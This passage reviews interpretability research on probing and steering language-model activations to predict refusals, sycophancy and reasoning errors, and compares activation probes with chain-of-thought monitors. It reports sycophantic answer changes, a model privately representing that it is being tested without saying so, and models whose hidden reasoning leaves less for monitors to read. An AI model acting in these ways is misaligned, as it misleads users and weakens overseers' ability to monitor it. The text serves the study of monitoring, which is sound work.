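Var(p) is the variation between prompts, and E[p(1 − p)] is the average variation between rollouts of the same prompt. The pre-reasoning state can account for all of the variation between prompts but none of the variation between rollouts.

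Suppose half the prompts lead to a refusal 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Then Var(p) is 0.16 and E[p(1 − p)] is 0.09, so even perfect knowledge of each prompt's refusal probability accounts for only 64% of the variance. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn refusal has a higher score than a randomly drawn non-refusal, with ties counted as half. The refusal comes from a high-probability prompt 90% of the time and the non-refusal from a low-probability prompt 90% of the time, so the refusal has the higher score in 81% of pairs. The scores tie in another 18%, so the best possible AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

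If every prompt has the same chance of leading to a refusal, whether 50% or 90%, Var(p) is zero and no probe on the pre-reasoning state can beat an AUROC of 0.5. In the 90% case, always predicting "refuse" would be right nine times out of ten, but a probe would have no differences between prompts to use in ranking them. If the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the highest possible AUROC is 0.83.

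An AUROC of 0.75 is therefore poor if the limit is 0.99 but close to the best possible if the limit is 0.76. Researchers can estimate the limit by sampling several rollouts per prompt, using some to estimate p and testing that estimate on the rest. If they used the same rollouts for both, with only one per prompt, the estimated limit would always be 1. With separate but small samples, the estimated limit tends to be too low, because noisy estimates of p rank the prompts less well than the true values would.

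Random sampling also makes a single rollout an unreliable label. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, who built a benchmark for methods of analysing chains of thought, based their test labels on repeated sampling. One task is to predict whether Qwen3-32B is about to stop thinking. The researchers cut a chain at some point, sampled 50 continuations, and kept the example only if at least 45 agreed, either by closing the thinking section 20 to 60 tokens later or by going on for more than 200 tokens. This makes the labels reliable but removes the cases in which sampling decides the outcome, so a method will probably score higher on such a test than on ordinary rollouts.

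### Recognising the question

A probe can also predict differences between prompts just by recognising the question. In *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, the blogger haliseker describes nearly being misled in this way. Two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered yes-or-no questions about 52 moral dilemmas. The user then took the opposite view and asked again. The Qwen-based model changed its answer 31.2% of the time, and the Llama-based model 11.9%.

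A probe on the activations predicted these changes with an AUROC of 0.788, but a predictor given only which dilemma the user had asked about reached 0.783. The model always gave way on some dilemmas and never on others, so the probe could do well by identifying the dilemma, without detecting sycophancy in the model's internal state.

To correct for this, haliseker centred the activations within each dilemma:

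x′ = x − (average activation for the same dilemma)

The probe has to rely on differences between runs of the same dilemma, because anything constant across those runs disappears. The linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.54, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.672 on dilemmas it hadn't seen in training. Activations were almost identical between runs where the model gave way and runs where it held firm, with a cosine similarity above 0.999. haliseker concludes that the words sampled during the reasoning determine whether the model gives way on a particular run. Consistent with this, a probe at the end of the reasoning did better than one at the prompt (0.702 against 0.571).

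Centring would have left only zeros if the prompts for each dilemma had been identical, but they varied because haliseker used three system prompts and the user's opinion depended on the model's first answer. The nonlinear probe may have detected those variations. It may also have recognised some kinds of dilemma by the spread of their activations, which centring doesn't remove.

Centring can remove a real signal too. The models were most sycophantic on dilemmas where they had been uncertain from the start, giving inconsistent first answers and hedging more. A pre-reasoning state that encodes this uncertainty would help predict sycophancy on new dilemmas, but centring removes the uncertainty signal if it is the same in every run of a dilemma. The result of 0.54 therefore shows only that a linear probe found almost nothing beyond what the dilemma itself predicts. The state may still contain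 information about the odds of sycophancy.

Testing on held-out questions is a weaker correction, because a probe can still learn that certain topics or styles of question tend to have a certain outcome. Training a classifier only on the text shows how much of the prediction such features explain. In *Why2Speak*, a classifier of this kind nearly matched the probe before the reasoning began.

The significance of a probe's lead over a text classifier depends on how good the classifier is. The model computes its pre-reasoning state from the prompt, so for a given model, the state can't contain information that the prompt lacks. If a probe beats a classifier based on word frequencies, the model has computed something that word frequencies don't capture. But a stronger language model that read the same prompt, and had seen enough examples of the first model's behavior, might predict the outcome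 just as well.

Ivanova and colleagues use a stricter control in several of their tasks, with equal or nearly equal numbers of positive and negative examples from each prompt, so that recognising the prompt does not help the probe. A probe on the pre-reasoning state would score about 0.5 on such a test because it gives the same output for every rollout of a prompt. A suitable control for that probe keeps the question the same and changes one detail of the prompt, such as which option a hint favours.

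Even a well-controlled test can leave it unclear what a method has detected. Another of their tasks is to determine from a chain of thought whether the model agreed with the user because of the user's stated opinion. A baseline that used only the entropy of the model's forced answers had an AUROC of 0.83, competitive with the best methods. A classifier that seems to detect sycophancy may therefore be detecting the model's uncertainty.

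### An imminent word mistaken for a decision

A probe that reads an answer partway through a chain of thought may be detecting the next word instead of a decision. Just before a model writes "Maria", its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name, whether Maria is the final answer or a candidate the model is about to reject. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* separates the next word from the decision by training two probes on the same activations, one to predict the candidate the model will name next and the other to predict its final answer.

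The main tests used artificial puzzles with several candidates, one of them correct. The models wrote out their reasoning with their thinking mode switched off, and the researchers kept only the chains that ended in the correct answer. They read the activations at the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, in chains where the correct one hadn't yet appeared, so the next name always differed from the final answer. They ran a similar test on logical-deduction problems from BIG-Bench Hard, where the correct answer could already have appeared in the text. The table shows each probe's accuracy, with chance accuracy in brackets.

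| Model and task | Next candidate named | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, artificial puzzles | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, artificial puzzles | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) |

The guessing rates differ because the next candidate at these positions is never the correct one, which leaves one fewer option.

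The final answer became readable only when Qwen was about to write it. On the artificial puzzles, the probe's accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. It fell to 38.9% two tokens after the answer appeared. A researcher who had tested only the token before the answer might have concluded that the answer was already fixed.

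A weak result for the final answer could also mean that the probe was bad at detecting answers. To check this, the researchers added an artificial signal for the correct answer to the activations and retrained the probe. On Qwen's puzzles, its accuracy was 97.5% with the signal at full strength and 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, compared with 22.1% without the signal. The probe could therefore have found a fairly weak signal, at least if the model encoded its answer in the same form as the artificial signal.

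They also replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. This experiment was exploratory, but it suggests that the activations can strongly influence which candidate the model names next while having little effect on its final answer.

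The next word isn't always what a probe predicts best, however. The researchers also tested Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU and an attention probe that read the whole chain so far. They again used only positions where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer. The probe for the next option beat always guessing the most common letter by 23 percentage points, and the probe for the final answer beat it by 63. The probe could predict the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it wasn't just solving the questions.

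The model, task, positions and kind of probe all changed between the two sets of tests, so it isn't clear which change reversed the result. The researchers tested two models on both tasks to find out, but the probes for the next candidate didn't train reliably on the artificial puzzles. They don't treat that failure as evidence that the information was missing.

A probe that predicts the model's answer may only be detecting the word the model is about to write. This is less of a problem at the last token of the prompt, because a reasoning model usually begins its chain with a word such as "Okay" instead of a candidate answer. When it does, a probe that predicts option C from that state can't be detecting that "C" is the next word. The problem returns if the prompt ends with "The answer is:", because the next word is then the answer.

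A probe's prediction at the end of the prompt can still depend on the phrase the model is about to write. In some models, the opening sentence of the chain of thought largely determines whether they refuse a request, so a probe that seems to predict refusal might be predicting that sentence. Training a second probe on the same state to predict how the chain will begin would test this. If the second probe's predictions explained most of the first probe's success, the state would mainly encode how the model starts to reason, which then influences the outcome.

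### Signals of error that don't fix the error

A signal can be free of all these confounds and still have no effect on what the model does. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a chain of thought would reach a wrong answer, then tried to use the signal to prevent the mistake. Most of their models were instruction-tuned and reasoned only because they were prompted to.

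On 200 held-out mathematics problems, the probe, applied at the end of Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.953. In a smaller test on 89 problems, it reached 0.787 after only the first step, compared with 0.590 for a classifier based on the words of that step. The model's self-reported confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models internally detect errors that they don't mention.

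The early result is less certain than the later one, since the 95% confidence interval for 0.787 runs from 0.634 to 0.840. The probe also read the activations after a step of reasoning, not at the end of the prompt. The text classifier saw only that first step, so its score doesn't show how well the problem's wording would have predicted failure. Much of the signal could reflect the problem's difficulty, as Bulut found for a similar probe four tokens into the chain.

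Yuan and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing correct and wrong chains for the same problem. Qwen2.5-3B produced both kinds of chain on 18 problems, and the average error score was 0.278 for the correct chains and 0.481 for the wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed similar gaps, but Qwen2.5-14B showed almost none. The one reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, showed no such gap either, although only 14 of its problems had both kinds of chain. These comparisons seem to use scores from finished chains, so they don't rule out difficulty as the explanation for the early signal.

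The researchers then tried to improve the models' answers in four ways:

- They removed the error direction from the activations while the model wrote. At the best of five strengths, accuracy rose from 53% to 56% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 60% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 47%.
- They sampled 12 chains per problem and chose the one with the lowest error score. This gave 62% for the smaller model and 70% for the larger one, while a majority vote gave 75% for both.
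- They asked the model to revise its solution. Accuracy rose by only one percentage point even when they sent back only the wrong solutions.
- They blended activations from a correct chain into a new attempt at the same problem. An even blend lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Their experiments support only the narrower conclusion that these ways of using the signal did little to correct mistakes. Using the signal to choose between finished chains or to decide when to ask for a revision tests whether it is useful, not whether it affects the model. Blending the activations made the output incoherent, so that experiment can't show what the error signal does in a working model. In the fourth experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which suggests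 the signal may have a causal effect. However, the reported percentages are consistent with a test on 15 problems, where this gain would be only two more correct answers.

A signal could also be causal without being able to fix an error. If it makes the model check its work, removing the signal would leave the mistake in place and make the model less likely to find it. A better test would be to strengthen the signal and measure whether the model rechecks its steps more often. Cheng and colleagues found an effect of this kind when they steered models along a direction for confidence.

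### What steering adds, and how it can mislead

Probing compares prompts that differ in many ways. Steering changes the activations but keeps the prompt the same, so the question's wording and difficulty can't explain a change in behaviour.

A comparison with a random push of the same size is still essential. On one borderline dilemma, haliseker found that adding a sycophancy vector, subtracting it, and adding a random vector all made the model give way to the user more often. Without the random vector, the effect of adding the sycophancy vector would have looked like a success. Haliseker also found that several steering methods had large effects in pilots of about 15 to 29 cases, but these effects shrank sharply with about 130. The two best methods reduced sycophancy by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

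Even with these checks, a strong push can produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, give a striking example. They first had a model reason through a question and saved its activations at every token. They then gave it the same question with an instruction to reply with only the answer, and replaced the activation at the last prompt token with each saved one in turn. Some replacements led to the correct answer and others didn't. For each question they calculated a direction

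d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

where c⁺ is the average of the saved activations that led to the correct answer and c⁻ is the average of those that didn't. Finally, they rotated the last prompt activation until it pointed along d, and let the model answer. They did this once, at one layer, before the model had written anything.

Across 25 tasks, this raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when the model reasoned ordinarily. With the rotation, the model wrote about 19 tokens per question, sometimes including short intermediate steps, compared with 197 for ordinary reasoning. But the researchers had used the correct answers to choose which activations went into each direction. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%, so the improvement depended on having a specific direction for each question.

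The experiment shows that the state at the end of the prompt can control the outcome. On this point it is more informative than the experiments by Cox and colleagues and by Esakkiraja and colleagues, who kept steering while the model wrote. It doesn't show that the model's ordinary state already contained the correct answer, because the rotation replaced that state's direction with one built from later reasoning.

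To find out whether a direction matters in normal use, researchers can compare the size of the steering change with the differences that occur naturally. Suppose prompts that lead to refusals average 2.1 along a direction and other prompts average 1.5, a difference of 0.6. If adding 6 changes 60% of the model's decisions but adding 0.6 changes only 2%, the direction can control refusals but probably explains few of them. Many published steering results use the strongest setting that still gives readable output, so they mainly show what a direction can do.

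Interventions can also make something that normally matters look unimportant. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers step by step, and changed one digit in its written working. On average, the next number matched the changed digit only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the sum into its final answer, it gave the original sum about half the time. These results look like evidence that the model often doesn't use its written steps.

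But this finding depended on where the researchers made the change. When they changed the activations in the middle layers instead of the text, the model mostly followed the altered number. Changes in earlier or later layers mostly left the original result unchanged. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect an inconsistency and the model then gets the answer another way. If so, the model might normally rely on its written steps and stop only when someone tampers with them.

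If researchers replace the pre-reasoning state and the outcome stays the same, the model may not normally use that state, or it may have recovered the information from earlier tokens of the prompt. The evidence would be more convincing if several interventions with different weaknesses agreed. Changing the state once at the end of the prompt tests whether it can affect the reasoning that follows. Training the model to make a different first guess, as Dang and colleagues did, changes what it computes without pushing its activations to unusual values.

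### Prediction in practice

A developer who wants a warning may not need to know whether a signal is causal, as long as it still works on new kinds of prompt. Ivanova and colleagues tested whether signals do so on nine difficult tasks. They compared three kinds of probe, a classifier based on word frequencies, and a CoT monitor using GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. For most tasks, a method's score was the share of positive cases it caught multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly passed. Guessing scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0.

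No method was best on every task. The probes and word-frequency classifiers beat the monitors on six of the nine tasks. They did especially well at predicting when Qwen3-32B would stop thinking, where all the probes had an AUROC above 0.90 even when trained on a different kind of question. On that task, the monitors did worse than guessing because they nearly always predicted that the model was about to stop.

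Scores on other tasks often fell sharply when the subject changed. In one task, monitors had to detect whether a professor's hint had influenced an answer. The researchers made every hint correct so that a monitor couldn't succeed by looking for wrong answers. Without examples, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 on familiar types of question and 0.46 on questions about everyday physical tasks. An attention probe scored highest on the new questions, at 0.67. In the sycophancy task, the best scores from monitors and probes were above 0.8 on moral dilemmas, but scores fell to chance when the subject was sarcasm. Part of that drop came from cut-offs that didn't suit the new data, since AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, fell less.

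In most of these tasks, the model has already started its chain of thought. The task closest to a forecast from the pre-reasoning state uses Gemma 3 27B, which isn't a reasoning model. The user repeatedly tells Gemma that its answer is wrong, and the prompt gives it a command it can use to delete itself if it becomes frustrated. Each method has to predict from the conversation so far whether the next reply will contain the command. The linear probe was one of the two best methods at a fixed cut-off, but the monitors that gave confidence scores had a similar AUROC, so they could rank the conversations about as well from the text as the probe could from the activations.

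The usefulness of a warning also depends on how often the behaviour occurs, which AUROC doesn't reflect. Suppose a probe catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 responses are harmful, it will flag 90 harmful and 4,995 harmless responses, so fewer than one flag in 50 will be correct. Such a probe may be good enough for choosing which responses to examine more closely, but not for blocking responses automatically.

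Probes also detect only what researchers have trained them to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended method. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they used the descriptions to find cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

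Anthropic now considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly. Its interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a chain-of-thought monitor to read. Lindsey also notes that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.
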